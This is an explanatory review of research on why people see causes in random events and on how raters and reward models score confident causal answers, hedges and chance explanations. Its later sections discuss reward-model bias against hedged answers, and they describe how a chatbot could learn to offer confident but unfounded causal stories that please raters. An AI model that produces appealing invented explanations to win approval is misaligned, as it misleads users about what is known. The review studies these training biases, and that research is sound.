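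The error also depends on wording. In a question about a health survey, the share of respondents who made it fell from 65% to 25% when Tversky and Kahneman asked how many people out of 100 fitted each description, instead of asking for percentages. People who misjudge randomness don't necessarily make conjunction errors. In *Latent Profile Analysis of Schizotypy and Paranormal Belief*, Denovan, Dagnall and colleagues (2018) gave 725 adults, mostly students, problems of both kinds. People with little belief in the paranormal did better than believers at judging randomness but no better on the conjunction problems. Some other studies have found that believers make more conjunction errors, so the evidence is mixed.

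### Does losing control make people see patterns?

A popular explanation for this is that people find randomness unpleasant and see order to feel safer. *Lacking Control Increases Illusory Pattern Perception* (Whitson and Galinsky, 2008) reported six experiments in support of it. In one, participants tried to work out a rule while receiving random feedback, which was meant to make them feel helpless. They then looked at 12 grainy pictures that contained no image. They saw something in 5.2 of the pictures on average, compared with 3.5 for people who had received no feedback. In other experiments, people who remembered a situation they couldn't control saw a stronger connection between a superstitious act and a later success, or were more inclined to suspect a conspiracy.

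In another experiment, participants read 16 positive and 8 negative statements about company A, and 8 positive and 4 negative statements about company B, so a third of the news about each company was bad. Participants who had first read that the stock market was volatile remembered an average of 5 negative statements about company B, and 25% of them chose to invest in it. Those who had read that the market was stable remembered an average of 3.9, and 58% chose company B.

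Each experiment had only about 25 to 50 participants. Whitson and Galinsky acknowledged that the samples were small, but argued that an effect has to be large to reach statistical significance in so small a group. For the same reason, small studies that reach significance tend to overestimate the effect. The P values for the main comparisons were all between 0.02 and 0.09, close to the usual cutoff of 0.05. This pattern is more typical of selective reporting than of large, reliable effects, although it doesn't prove that results were selectively reported.

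*Experimental manipulations of control do not increase illusory pattern perception* (van Elk and Lodder, 2018) reports seven later experiments on whether threatening people's sense of control increases magical thinking, conspiracy beliefs, paranormal beliefs and the tendency to detect other agents. The threats had no clear effect on any of these, and the statistical analysis favoured no effect. When van Elk and Lodder reanalysed the earlier studies, they found a fairly small effect and strong signs that journals had mostly published the positive results.

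They most doubt the method of asking people to recall a time when they lacked control, which may not make anyone feel less in control now. Losing a job or falling ill could have a stronger effect than remembering it. But so far, the claim that a brief loss of control makes people see patterns has little reliable support, and people make the errors in the contingency and coin experiments without such a loss.

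### Random sequences and conspiracy theories

People who see patterns in randomness more readily than others might also be more inclined to see plots behind unrelated events. Van Prooijen, Douglas and De Inocencio tested this in five online studies of Americans, reported in *Connecting the dots* (2017). In the first, 264 people looked at 100 computer-generated coin tosses, in sets of ten, and rated each set from 1 (completely random) to 7 (completely determined). They also rated how strongly they believed well-known conspiracy theories, such as that the US government knew about the 9/11 attacks in advance, and others that the researchers had made up about the energy drink Red Bull. Participants also answered a questionnaire about supernatural beliefs.

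People who saw more order in the tosses believed more of all three. A later study of 214 people used modern art instead of coin tosses. One group rated how much pattern they saw in Jackson Pollock's drip paintings, and the other rated Victor Vasarely's geometric ones. The table gives the correlations, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

| Where people saw patterns | Well-known conspiracy theories | Invented conspiracy theories | Supernatural beliefs |
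|---|---|---|---|
| Random coin tosses | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Pollock's paintings | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Vasarely's paintings | 0.00 | 0.03 | −0.31 |

Conspiracy belief was associated with seeing patterns where most people saw none, but was unrelated to noticing obvious ones. The correlation of 0.37 is moderate, and means that differences in how people judged the coins account for about 14% of the differences in belief. Careless answering could explain part of this link. Someone who clicks near the middle of every scale will report too much pattern in Pollock and too little in Vasarely, and will also score above average on supernatural belief, since most people's answers there were low. That could produce the −0.31 correlation. It would explain less of the link with conspiracy belief, because the average score there was near the middle.

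The evidence that seeing patterns causes belief in conspiracies or the supernatural is weaker. In another study, van Prooijen and colleagues told some of the 223 participants to look for patterns in coin tosses and told the rest that the tosses were random. Those who looked for patterns saw more of them, with an average of 4.0 against 3.3, but they weren't any more inclined to believe in conspiracies or the supernatural. The researchers report that the instruction had an indirect effect on belief through the patterns people saw, but they acknowledge that the link between seeing patterns and belief is still only a correlation.

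Conspiracy theories may also lead people to see patterns in events. In a study of 228 people, those who read an article supporting conspiracy theories about government surveillance and 9/11 agreed more strongly that world events are connected than those who read an article rejecting them (4.7 against 4.4 on a seven-point scale). They also believed slightly more in unrelated conspiracy theories, but not in fictitious ones or in the supernatural.

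In 2015, Sebastian Dieguez, Pascal Wagner-Egger and Nicolas Gauvrit had found no relation, across three studies, between belief in conspiracy theories and how people judged the randomness of short sequences. Unlike the coin tosses, these sequences were strings of 12 results chosen to range from simple to complex. The simplest repeated a single result 12 times, which a fair coin would do in about one of every 2,000 sets of 12 tosses.

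Van Prooijen and colleagues suggest that strings with an obvious pattern hid the relation, because calling them non-random is correct. Suppose half the strings are random and half have an obvious pattern. One person rates every string 4 out of 7 for order. Another rates the random ones 1 and the patterned ones 7. Both average 4, but only the first person sees order in the random strings. The difference between the Pollock and Vasarely paintings fits this explanation.

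They also point out that Dieguez and colleagues mostly tested students, and that earlier research had linked paranormal belief to errors about probability in the general public but not at universities. Rodríguez-Ferreiro's results count somewhat against this second explanation. Among the Barcelona students, those who most avoided repeats when imitating coin tosses were more likely to believe in pseudoscience such as homeopathy. However, this result concerns producing random sequences rather than judging them, and belief in pseudoscience rather than in conspiracy theories. Settling the disagreement would require giving the same people both kinds of sequence and scoring their answers to each separately.

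### Seeing a cause and preferring an explanation

More recently, in *Between moral judgment and randomness*, Bandaranayake (2026) proposed the "Randomness Intolerance Hypothesis", which holds that people can tolerate only so much randomness in the important events of their lives. Someone who falls ill may therefore explain the illness as a punishment or as part of a larger purpose, even though it was bad luck. The paper illustrates the idea with clinical cases but doesn't test it. If the hypothesis is right, people should be less willing to accept chance as the explanation for a child's cancer than for a fund's good years. It can't explain the coin experiments, where people found meaning in events that hardly mattered to them. Finding a cause isn't always comforting either, since Bandaranayake notes that seeing illness as a punishment can bring guilt and fear.

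Unlike nearly everyone in these studies, raters read two finished answers, one of which may suggest an explanation they would never have thought of. Participants in the contingency experiment saw the evidence and formed a judgment alone. Reading a suggested explanation could make raters more receptive to an answer that attributes an event to chance. Dolan reports that the Barcelona students also picked explanations for coincidences from a list that included destiny, intuition and extrasensory perception, and that they picked "pure chance" most often. In an experiment that Barreiro and colleagues recount, people offered less money for a multivitamin after reading that ordinary diets already contain enough vitamins. But that explanation replaced one cause with another, so the experiment doesn't show whether "it was luck" would have worked as well.

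Reading a finished answer could just as easily lead raters to prefer the causal story. A rater who sees nothing remarkable in five good years might still choose the answer about patience and neglected companies, because it is more interesting or seems to teach something about investing. That rater would start without a causal illusion but might acquire one from the chatbot.

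## What makes an explanation satisfying, and how chance answers fare

When raters compare two answers to "Why has this fund beaten the market five years running?", they are judging explanations, even if their instructions only ask which answer is more helpful. People like an explanation for several reasons, such as its simplicity or the number of facts it accounts for. Most of these reasons are sensible, but some count against a chance answer even when it is correct.

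### Scoring an explanation

Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2020), in *From Probability to Consilience*, argue that these reasons are parts of a single calculation. They start from Bayes' rule and take logarithms, which turn its multiplications into additions. For a hypothesis H and a set of facts,

log P(H | facts) = descriptiveness + co-explanation + log P(H) + constant

The constant is the same for every hypothesis, so it can't affect a comparison. The first two terms describe how well the hypothesis fits the facts:

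descriptiveness = the sum of log P(fact | H) over all the facts

co-explanation = log [P(all the facts together | H) / the product of P(fact | H) over all the facts]

Descriptiveness measures how well the hypothesis predicts each fact on its own. Co-explanation measures how much more likely the facts are to occur together under the hypothesis than if they were independent. P(H) is the prior probability of the hypothesis, in which Wojtowicz and DeDeo include both simplicity and background knowledge.

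If events are independent under a hypothesis, their joint probability is the product of their separate probabilities. The ratio in the second formula is then 1, and its logarithm is 0. A hypothesis of independent chance events therefore has zero co-explanation by definition, no matter how often such hypotheses are right.

Suppose burglars break into three houses on the same street in one week, and each house had a 10% chance of a break-in that week. If the burglaries are independent, the probability of all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.001. A neighbour suspects a gang. Under the gang hypothesis each house might still have a 10% chance, because the gang could have gone elsewhere that week, but the chance of all three break-ins could be 5%, because a gang that does come usually tries several houses. The gang hypothesis then makes the three burglaries 50 times as likely as chance does. Finally,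 suppose that only one street in 1,000 has such a gang. All these figures are invented. In natural logarithms, the two hypotheses score as follows:

| | Chance | Gang |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptiveness | −6.9 | −6.9 |
| Co-explanation | 0.0 | 3.9 |
| Log of the prior | 0.0 | −6.9 |
| Total | −6.9 | −9.9 |

The log odds favor chance by 3.0, so chance is about 20 times as probable as the gang. The burglaries are a coincidence in Griffiths's sense, because they support the gang hypothesis without making it believable.

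Someone who considered only how well each hypothesis fits the facts would favor the gang by 50 to 1. Someone who gave the prior half its proper weight would still favor the gang by about 1.6 to 1, which would be a serious mistake. But if one street in 20 had such a gang, the gang would be the better answer, by 2.6 to 1, so valuing co-explanation is not an error in itself.

Doctors need it too, because some symptoms tend to occur together. Wojtowicz and DeDeo cite an experiment in which Douglas Medin and colleagues taught people about an invented disease from past cases, then asked which of two new patients was more likely to have it. Participants considered both whether each symptom was typical of the disease and whether symptoms that had gone together in past cases did so in the new patient.

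The skill hypothesis about the fund has a different advantage over luck: it has more descriptiveness, because it gives each win a probability of 0.7 instead of 0.5. Like luck, it has zero co-explanation, because the skilled manager in the earlier example had a 70% chance every year, whatever happened in the other years. Raters can easily see that a story fits the fund's record, but they can't tell how rare skilled managers are unless they already know or read it in one of the answers.

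### Do conspiracy theories win by connecting everything?

Wojtowicz and DeDeo also use their account to explain the appeal of conspiracy theories. The official account of an event often leaves a few odd facts unexplained and treats many others as unrelated. A conspiracy theory can explain the odd facts and trace the others to the same hidden group, so it scores well on descriptiveness and co-explanation. It also looks simple, because one group is behind everything. But it becomes more complicated as its supporters try to explain the evidence against it and why nobody has exposed the plot. On this view, believers make the same mistake as the neighbour who is sure about the gang. Wojtowicz and DeDeo add that some conspiracies are real and that the evidence for one can be strong.

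The correlation between conspiracy belief and seeing patterns in coin tosses fits this argument, but two studies of the explanations themselves give it little support. In *Go Big or Go Hoax*, Marsh and Kleinberg collected conspiracy theories about 40 topics that most people knew little about. One theory was that the singer Avril Lavigne had died and a look-alike had replaced her. They matched each theory with a fact-based account of about the same length. Then 400 Americans each read 20 accounts, either all conspiracy theories or all fact-based, and rated them from 0 to 100.

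| Average rating | Conspiracy theories | Fact-based accounts |
|---|---|---|
| How much the account explains | 32.3 | 45.3 |
| How well new discoveries would fit it | 35.1 | 55.5 |
| How much participants believed it | 26.4 | 57.2 |

Participants thought the conspiracy theories explained less than the fact-based accounts for all five kinds of topic, from celebrities to health. Those who thought the accounts explained more also believed them more, with a correlation of 0.79 for conspiracy theories and 0.51 for fact-based accounts. People may believe theories because they seem to explain a lot, or believing a theory may make it seem to explain more.

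The study tests only part of the argument. Each passage dealt with a single topic, so participants never judged a theory that ties many events together. They also rated how many things an account explained, which is different from how well it connected them.

Hattersley, Orchinik and colleagues, in *Individual Preferences for descriptiveness and co-explanation in evaluating explanations*, separated these two qualities. They asked British psychology students to decide which of two variants of a virus had infected an alien with three symptoms. Students saw the symptoms of 19 earlier patients with each variant, none of whom had all three. The researchers then calculated the scores as if the new patient were the twentieth. In one example, the symptoms had separate probabilities of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.5 under the first variant and 0.5 each under the second:

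| | First variant | Second variant |
|---|---|---|
| Product of the separate probabilities | 0.175 | 0.125 |
| Probability of all three together | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Ratio (co-explanation before taking the log) | 0.29 | 0.40 |

Both variants make the full set of symptoms equally likely, so preferring the first suggests a taste for descriptiveness and preferring the second a taste for co-explanation. The 109 students in the analysis chose the more descriptive variant 64% of the time. Students more inclined to believe in conspiracies were no more drawn to co-explanation. The correlation was −0.07, indistinguishable from zero, and one as strong as the 0.37 in the coin-toss study would very probably have been detected in a sample of this size.

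However, 41% of the students said they had looked for the variant in which symptoms occurred together most often. That was always the more descriptive variant because of how the researchers had built the task. The scoring therefore counted these students' choices as a preference for descriptiveness, although they cared about connections between symptoms.

People don't always prefer explanations that connect more things, either. Wojtowicz and DeDeo cite an experiment in which people considered why a woman called Lois had painted her nails in the shower. They tended to prefer the explanation that she was afraid of spilling nail polish on her antique rug over the explanation that she was obsessive-compulsive, although the second would connect this act with many other things she might do.

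Neither study of conspiracy theories examined whether believers neglect the prior, the mistake that leads to the wrong answer about the burglaries. Researchers could test this by telling people how rare gangs are and checking whether believers use that figure less than others do.

### Fewer causes

A chance answer needs no special cause, so simplicity might seem to favour it. *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation* (Lombrozo, 2007) tested how much people value simplicity by asking students to diagnose an alien with sore "minttels" and purple spots. Tritchet's syndrome always caused both symptoms, Morad's disease caused only the sore minttels, and a Humel infection caused only the spots. When students weren't told how common the illnesses were, 96% chose Tritchet's syndrome alone as the most satisfying explanation.

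That may have been sound reasoning, because having two illnesses is usually less likely than having one. In a second experiment, Lombrozo therefore told 144 students how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each illness. In one version, 50 had the illness that caused both symptoms, while 610 and 620 had the other two, which made the two-illness explanation ten times as likely. Still, 39% of the students who read this version chose the single illness. Across all versions, the students as a group chose as if they had first thought the single illness about four times as likely as the pair, then correctly adjusted for the figures.

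This preference largely disappeared when students didn't have to combine the figures themselves. In a version where the pair was 1.5 times as likely as the single illness, 61% chose the single illness. When Lombrozo also told students how many aliens had both illnesses in the pair, only 17% did. Asking for the "most likely" explanation instead of the "most satisfying" one made less difference, with 46% choosing the single illness. A chance answer about the fund might similarly do better if it included separate counts of the lucky and the skilled managers with perfect records.

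Whether a chance answer seems simple also depends on what people count. Pacer and Lombrozo, in *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, found that people mainly count the causes an explanation leaves unexplained. In one version of their first experiment, two diseases together caused an alien's symptoms. The alien could have caught them separately, or a third disease could have caused both. Most participants (83%) preferred the explanation with the third disease, even though it named three diseases instead of two, because it left only one unexplained. In another version, adding an earlier disease to a chain didn't reduce the number of unexplained causes, and only 44% chose the longer explanation.

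The first experiment had only 36 participants, but a second with 291 gave similar results. This time people also saw how often the diseases occurred together. They still favoured the common cause, as if they had given it a 69% probability before seeing those figures.

Counted this way, chance is the more complicated answer, because it leaves three separate burglaries unexplained while a gang leaves only one thing unexplained. This extends the finding beyond the disease explanations that Pacer and Lombrozo tested. But it suggests that a preference for simplicity may not help chance answers much when several events need explaining.

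### More causes

People sometimes prefer explanations with more causes. Lim and Oppenheimer, in *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching*, describe an experiment in which Jeffrey Zemla and colleagues asked people to rate answers to real questions. One question was why China's population wasn't shrinking after 35 years of the one-child policy. One answer said that the policy exempted ethnic minorities and rural people. Another said that people were living longer and that wealthier couples could pay the fine. A third combined these two answers. Each participant read one answer to each of six questions, and 75 of the 90 gave the combined answers higher ratings on average than the single ones.

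The joined answers were also longer and more detailed, so the number of causes may not be the only reason they did well. Zemla and colleagues suggested that each added cause makes the outcome seem more inevitable. In Lombrozo's experiments, one illness was enough to guarantee the symptoms, so a second didn't make them any more likely. Zemla and colleagues also suggested that people who aren't asked whether a cause is real may assume that it is.

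Both suggestions, if correct, would put chance answers at a disadvantage. A story about the fund can add causes such as patience, low debt and neglected companies until five good years seem inevitable, whereas the chance answer implies that the manager could easily have failed. If raters also take the listed causes for granted, they have no reason to mark the story down for each extra claim that might be false.

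Lim and Oppenheimer propose that people want an explanation to be about as complex as the event it explains. They described events such as a university's successful year or a baseball team's run of bad seasons, using either one detail or three. In their first study, 286 participants rated how complex an explanation each event needed on a nine-point scale, averaging 5.59 for events with three details and 4.95 for events with one. In another study, 523 people rated how satisfying they found explanations that earlier participants had written. Each extra point of complexity raised satisfaction by 0.52 points for events with three details and by 0.24 points for events with one.

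Complex explanations did better even for simple events. They mostly contained more elaboration rather than more causes, which suggests that people were rewarding detail. Bad luck may well have played a part in an event like a baseball team's losing run, but the researchers didn't analyse whether any explanations mentioned luck or how people judged those that did.

A one-line answer that the fund was lucky would probably seem inadequate for a five-year record. But a chance answer can give detail by explaining how many funds compete, how many should succeed by luck and why people hear mostly about the winners. If raters mainly want detail, they could rate that answer as highly as the story.

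Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation*, try to explain why people prefer simple explanations in some cases and complex ones in others. They suggest that people use two opposing rules of thumb. One is that a single cause is more likely to be present than several, and the other is that several causes are more likely to produce the effect. Participants who read about imaginary creatures thought that a creature was more likely to have one disease than two. Other participants thought that a creature with two diseases was more likely to develop both symptoms, although the text gave no probabilities.

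The second rule matters only if causes sometimes fail to produce their effects. Johnson and colleagues tested this with 66 people, who rated their preference on a scale from −5 (strongly prefer one disease) to 5 (strongly prefer two). They chose the probabilities so that both explanations predicted the symptoms about equally well. For example, a single disease might cause both symptoms 80% of the time, while two diseases each caused one symptom 90% of the time, so together they would cause both symptoms 81% of the time.

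| How often each disease in the pair causes its symptom | Average preference |
|---|---|
| 100% | −3.81 |
| 90% | −3.00 |
| 80% | −2.50 |
| 70% | −2.48 |

People still clearly preferred one disease in every version, but they were more willing to accept an extra one when the diseases didn't always cause symptoms. If the same applies to investment, telling raters that skill doesn't always lead to good returns could make them more receptive to an explanation with several causes. The experiment didn't test whether this kind of randomness also makes people more willing to accept that there was no special cause.

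### Explanations that change how people see the evidence

The order in which people hear the facts can affect what they conclude. Lombrozo cites research by Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie in which jury decisions depended on whether witnesses appeared in a random order or in one that told a causal story. She also cites studies in which people judged an event more probable after thinking of possible explanations for it. A story about the fund can lead the reader from the manager's method to the profits, while a chance answer has no such sequence. Jurors were deciding what had happened, though, rather than choosing the better of two written answers.

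Choosing an explanation may change how people remember the evidence. In Lombrozo's third experiment, 108 students saw pictures of aliens, some with each disease, and later estimated how common the diseases were. About 7% of the aliens had the disease that could explain both symptoms. In the two versions where a pair of diseases was the much more likely explanation, students who still chose the single disease estimated that 19% and 29% of aliens had it, while those who chose the pair estimated 8% and 10%. This experiment couldn't rule out that poor estimates had led students to choose the single disease. Pacer and Lombrozo later varied whether people explained before or after estimating, and concluded that committing to an unlikely simple explanation does distort memory.

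Cao and Feigenson (2022), in *Children's representations of coincidences*, asked adults and children about short stories in which several things happened together. Some of the stories included information that could explain why. The participants were 117 adults and 94 children aged four to ten, according to Kara-Yakoubian (2024) in *Adults and children judge coincidences differently, study reveals*. When a story offered a possible explanation, both adults and children were less likely to call the events a coincidence, more likely to think there was a reason for them and less surprised by them.

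When a story included no explanation, adults and older children were more likely to see a coincidence as more of the events matched, but less likely to once all of them did, perhaps because they suspected a hidden cause. This is reasonable, since more matches are stronger evidence against chance. Believing a story's explanation can also be reasonable. The researchers didn't know the events in the stories to be random, so the experiment doesn't show that people wrongly accept causes. But a chatbot's causal narrative contains the same kind of explanation, and a rater who might have called the fund's record a coincidence could change their mind after reading it.

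### Chance as a rival explanation

None of these experiments asked people whether they found a causal explanation or "it was chance" more satisfying. Pacer and Lombrozo offered a third option, in which the alien had the symptoms but none of the diseases, and nobody in their first experiment chose it. However, this option conflicted with the instructions, which said that nothing but those diseases was known to cause the symptoms. It also implied an unknown cause rather than chance.

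Griffiths's students and the Barcelona students who explained coincidences could answer "chance", but they were reporting what they believed, not which explanation they found more satisfying. Their alternatives also included psychic powers and extrasensory perception, which many people reject whatever the evidence. A manager's patience in buying neglected companies is a much more believable alternative to chance, and raters could prefer that explanation even if they suspect that luck played a large part in the manager's results.

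## What raters and reward models prefer

No published study appears to have compared how raters or reward models score a causal explanation of an event and an otherwise matched answer that attributes the event to chance. The closest studies provide only indirect evidence. They compare hedged answers with direct ones, search existing preference data for patterns, or ask people to rate a chatbot that argued for a conspiracy theory.

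### Answers that begin with a hedge

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, gave an early public reward model questions about capital cities, with answers worded in different ways. Plain answers scored 4.03 on average. Answers expressing certainty, such as "I'm certain it's", averaged 0.82, and hedged answers, such as "I think it's", averaged −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the 5.89-point gap between plain and hedged answers implies that raters would choose the plain one 99.7% of the time.

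Human raters penalized hedging far less than the reward model did. Zhou and colleagues searched the preference datasets behind this reward model and found that raters chose hedged text 9% less often than plain text, a preference equivalent to less than half a point of reward. Raters also chose plain text 9% more often than text with phrases like "I'm certain". The two tests aren't fully comparable, because a hedge is most of what distinguishes one short answer about a capital from another but only a small part of a long summary. Still, the reward model may have learned a severe penalty from the raters' mild dislike of hedging.

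Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested the same reward model again, along with four newer ones that were near the top of a leading ranking. They first set out how a reward model that knows a subject should score four kinds of answer:

r(C) ≥ r(C + U) ≥ r(I + U) ≥ r(I)

C is a correct answer, I is an incorrect one, and U is an expression of uncertainty, here the opening "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Correct answers should score higher than incorrect ones, however they are worded. A hedge should lower a correct answer's score but raise an incorrect answer's score, because it warns the reader.

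All five reward models broke this rule by scoring a wrong answer higher without a hedge than with one. They also ranked the correct answer above a wrong one less often when the correct answer began with the hedge, which lowered their accuracy by 22.6% on average. The questions came from tests of mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge.

An answer that attributes the fund's results to chance and begins with such a hedge could therefore score lower than a confident story about their cause. The chatbot would then learn to tell the story, even though neither the raters nor the reward model favored answers for naming a cause.

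Fein and colleagues can remove much of this bias without retraining the reward model. Before a reward model gives its score, it represents the question and answer as a long list of numbers, h. The researchers average these lists over many hedged answers, do the same for direct versions of the same answers, and subtract one average from the other. Scaled to length 1, the difference is a direction, p, that represents hedging. They then subtract the part of h that lies along p:

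h_corrected = h − α(p · h)p

The dot product p · h measures how far h extends in the hedging direction, and α sets how much of that to remove. For example, if h is (3, 4) and p is (0, 1), then p · h is 4, and setting α to 1 gives (3, 0). The reward model's last layer computes its score from the corrected list, so it can no longer add or subtract points for anything along p.

After this correction, all five models penalised hedges less. They still scored direct answers above hedged ones when they had ranked the plain versions correctly, but now favoured the hedged answers when they had ranked the plain versions wrongly. Average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%. The correction would help a hedged answer that cites chance score better against a confident causal story. It probably wouldn't remove a penalty for the chance explanation itself, because the pairs that define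 p give the same answer and differ only in the hedge.

Language models used in place of human raters have a similar bias. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) reports that most of the models it tested marked answers down for wording that expressed certainty or uncertainty, especially hedges, although the wording didn't affect the answers' correctness. The paper also warns that these models may not judge such answers as people would. Developers who replace raters with models could therefore increase the penalty for hedging.

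### Is "it was luck" a hedge?

The penalty for hedging may not apply to a firm "that was luck", because a chance answer describes the event rather than the speaker's knowledge. The best evidence that people treat chance answers and hedges differently comes from *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018), which reports 11 studies with 4,806 participants. In most of them, people predicted the results of that day's basketball or baseball games after receiving advice based on betting odds. The researchers separately varied how certain the advice was and how confident the adviser sounded.

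| Wording of the advice | Rating compared with a flat "The Cubs will win" |
|---|---|
| "There is a 57% chance" that the Cubs will win | Higher |
| "There is about a 57% chance" that they will win | Higher |
| "I am 57% confident" that they will win | The same |
| The Cubs "will probably win" | Lower |

Gaertig and Simmons found that advisers who began with "I am not sure but" got worse ratings than advisers who sounded confident. When participants chose between an adviser who gave approximate chances and one who made definite predictions, more than 80% chose the first. Gaertig and Simmons concluded that advisers benefit from sounding confident but not from "communicating false certainty".

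They later tested whether people also act on such advice. In 12 further studies with 17,615 participants, reported in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice* (2023), each person made a forecast and then saw an adviser's. Some saw only a best guess, such as 45 points in a football game, and others also saw a range, such as a 75% chance of between 30 and 60 points. In all but one study, people were more inclined to use the adviser's forecast when it came with a range, though not every difference was statistically significant.

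These results suggest that small changes in wording could matter a lot for the fund answer. "It was probably luck" contains "probably", the one word that lowered ratings even when the adviser sounded confident. "There's about a 90% chance that this was luck" makes the same claim and matches the earlier calculation for a manager with a perfect five-year record. "It was luck" may also sound confident, even without words that express certainty. When Zhou and colleagues asked 25 people whether they would rely on a chatbot's answer or look it up, participants relied on plain statements almost 90% of the time, about as often as on statements that claimed certainty. They looked up about 90% of the hedged answers.

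A claim of certainty may be more credible when it is about the world than when it is about the speaker, as the title of *“I am certain” is less credible than “It is certain”* (2024) indicates.

However, someone told that a baseball team has a 57% chance of winning still knows which team to back, whereas an investor told that a fund's record was luck learns mainly that there is nothing to copy. Gaertig and Simmons also found that people liked uncertain advice more, relative to certain advice, when the stated probability was higher. A probability close to 50% is of little use for choosing a team, and an explanation that credits luck may seem similarly unhelpful to someone hoping for a method.

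Preferences also depend on whether people think the outcome is random. Rude, Fox and Hershfield (2023), in *Evaluating Point and Range Predictions Under Epistemic vs. Aleatory Uncertainty*, asked 299 people to compare two financial advisers. One predicted that an investment of $2,500 would grow to $6,000 in ten years, and the other predicted $5,000 to $7,000. People who saw the return as a matter of chance tended to prefer the range, and people who thought it was knowable in advance tended to prefer the single figure, with a correlation of 0.43. If explanations work the same way, answers that cite chance would do worst with raters who wrongly think a random event was knowable in advance.

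Raters' thinking styles could also affect what they prefer. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (Palmeira and Heath, 2025) found that people who tend to think reflectively saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones.

Chopra, Haaland and colleagues tested how economists judge studies that find no clear effect, a result closer to chance than to a cause. About 500 economists from leading departments each read descriptions of four hypothetical studies based on real ones (University of Copenhagen, 2023). They considered studies without a clear effect less important, lower in quality and less publishable than otherwise identical studies that found one. They also thought the estimates were less precise, although the precision was the same.

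The penalty was larger when experts had predicted a large effect. So a rater who expects the fund manager to be skilled might think that "it was luck" came from a less careful analyst. But finding no clear effect is a weaker claim than saying that an outcome was due to chance, as the basketball research showed. Economists, unlike ordinary raters, also have professional reasons to value positive findings. The study gives some reason to expect a penalty for confident chance answers, but the sports studies suggest it would be smaller than the penalty for hedges.

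### What preference data can teach

Existing preference datasets contain many thousands of choices, but nobody designed them to compare answers that give a cause with answers that attribute an event to chance. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) developed a method to identify which differences between answers appear in such data and which of them correlate with raters' choices. They applied it to seven datasets after removing questions with an objectively correct answer, such as mathematics and coding problems.

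They turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and subtracted one list from the other for each pair. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to describe these differences using 32 features, of which only about four apply to a typical pair. To put each feature into words, such as "uses emojis", they gave a language model five pairs in which the feature was strong. They had another language model use the description to label 300 other pairs, and kept the feature only if those labels matched it reasonably well.

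Finally, they estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, controlling for the difference in length between the two answers. The table lists the features closest to hedging or firmness.

| Dataset | What the answer does | Change in win rate, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Gives direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question | +7 |
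| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 |
| Community Alignment | Makes the answer depend on the user's preferences and circumstances | +1 (not significant) |

HH-RLHF is Anthropic's dataset, and the Reddit dataset comes from Reddit users. Raters for PRISM and Community Alignment held conversations about values, and PRISM's raters often discussed contentious subjects like abortion and religion. This may explain why firmness did badly in PRISM, since people often want a chatbot to be balanced on such topics. But they didn't want it to avoid the subject, and answers that declined to express a personal opinion on controversial topics lost 14 points.

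So raters don't dislike every kind of qualification, and their reaction depends on the question and the setting. The HH-RLHF result is hard to apply to answers that attribute an event to chance, because the feature combines expressing uncertainty with deflecting the question. Raters might have accepted an uncertain answer that still helped them. The two findings also aren't fully independent, because HH-RLHF was among the datasets that Zhou and colleagues searched.

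Movva and colleagues stress that a dataset can only measure a preference if the paired answers differ in the relevant way. The Bradley-Terry formula shows why. Suppose that a reward model scores an answer by adding up points for its features, so that r = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and so on, where x is the amount of a feature and w is the number of points it earns. The probability of choosing A then depends on

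r_A − r_B = w₁(x_A1 − x_B1) + w₂(x_A2 − x_B2) + …

If both answers name a cause, they have the same amount of that feature, so its term is zero. The predicted choice is then the same for any value of w, the weight on naming causes, so the pair provides no information about w. Real reward models are more complicated than a sum, but they have the same problem. If both answers explain the fund's performance by pointing to its manager, the comparison doesn't include an answer that attributes it to chance.

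This could happen often, because developers commonly take both answers from the same model. If a model tells the story 90% of the time and the two answers are independent, both will tell the story in 81% of pairs, and raters can choose between the story and chance in only 18%. If it tells the story 99% of the time, they can choose in only about 2%. Raters would have to judge at least 400 pairs with that choice before a 55% preference for the story could be clearly distinguished from an even split.

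PRISM and Community Alignment show how much the choice of answers matters. Both projects instructed raters to start conversations guided by their values. PRISM took its answers from 21 models, and the answers differed mostly in style, tone and willingness to engage with the question. For Community Alignment, a single model wrote four answers with deliberately diverse values, so the answers differed more in content, such as whether they mentioned the environment. Developers could similarly ask a model for one answer that credits skill and one that credits luck.

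Without such pairs, a reward model has to extrapolate from other features to score any answer that the chatbot writes during training and that attributes an event to chance. Movva and colleagues found a case where this could go wrong. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised sustainability lost 34 points, apparently because sustainability had little to do with what users had asked. A reward model might learn to penalise the topic even where it is relevant. Similarly, a reward model trained on raters' rejections of evasive answers might penalise "it was luck" as another evasion. The chatbot would then produce more causal stories, even though no rater had ever chosen between a story and chance.

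Movva and colleagues' features could miss a preference about causes even if the data contained one. With 32 features per dataset, the method finds common differences, and answers that attribute an event to chance may be too rare to get their own feature. The features also captured only about two-thirds of what a trained reward model could predict about raters' choices. The lists of numbers probably contain little information about whether an answer is correct, so the method couldn't easily distinguish a preference for true causes from a preference for invented ones.

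### Do raters have a preference at all?

A rater asked to compare two answers about fund managers and luck has to pick one, even if they have never thought about the subject. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many such choices don't reflect a real preference. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, and may answer differently a few months later. People also form preferences on the spot from whatever stands out, such as the wording or order of the options.

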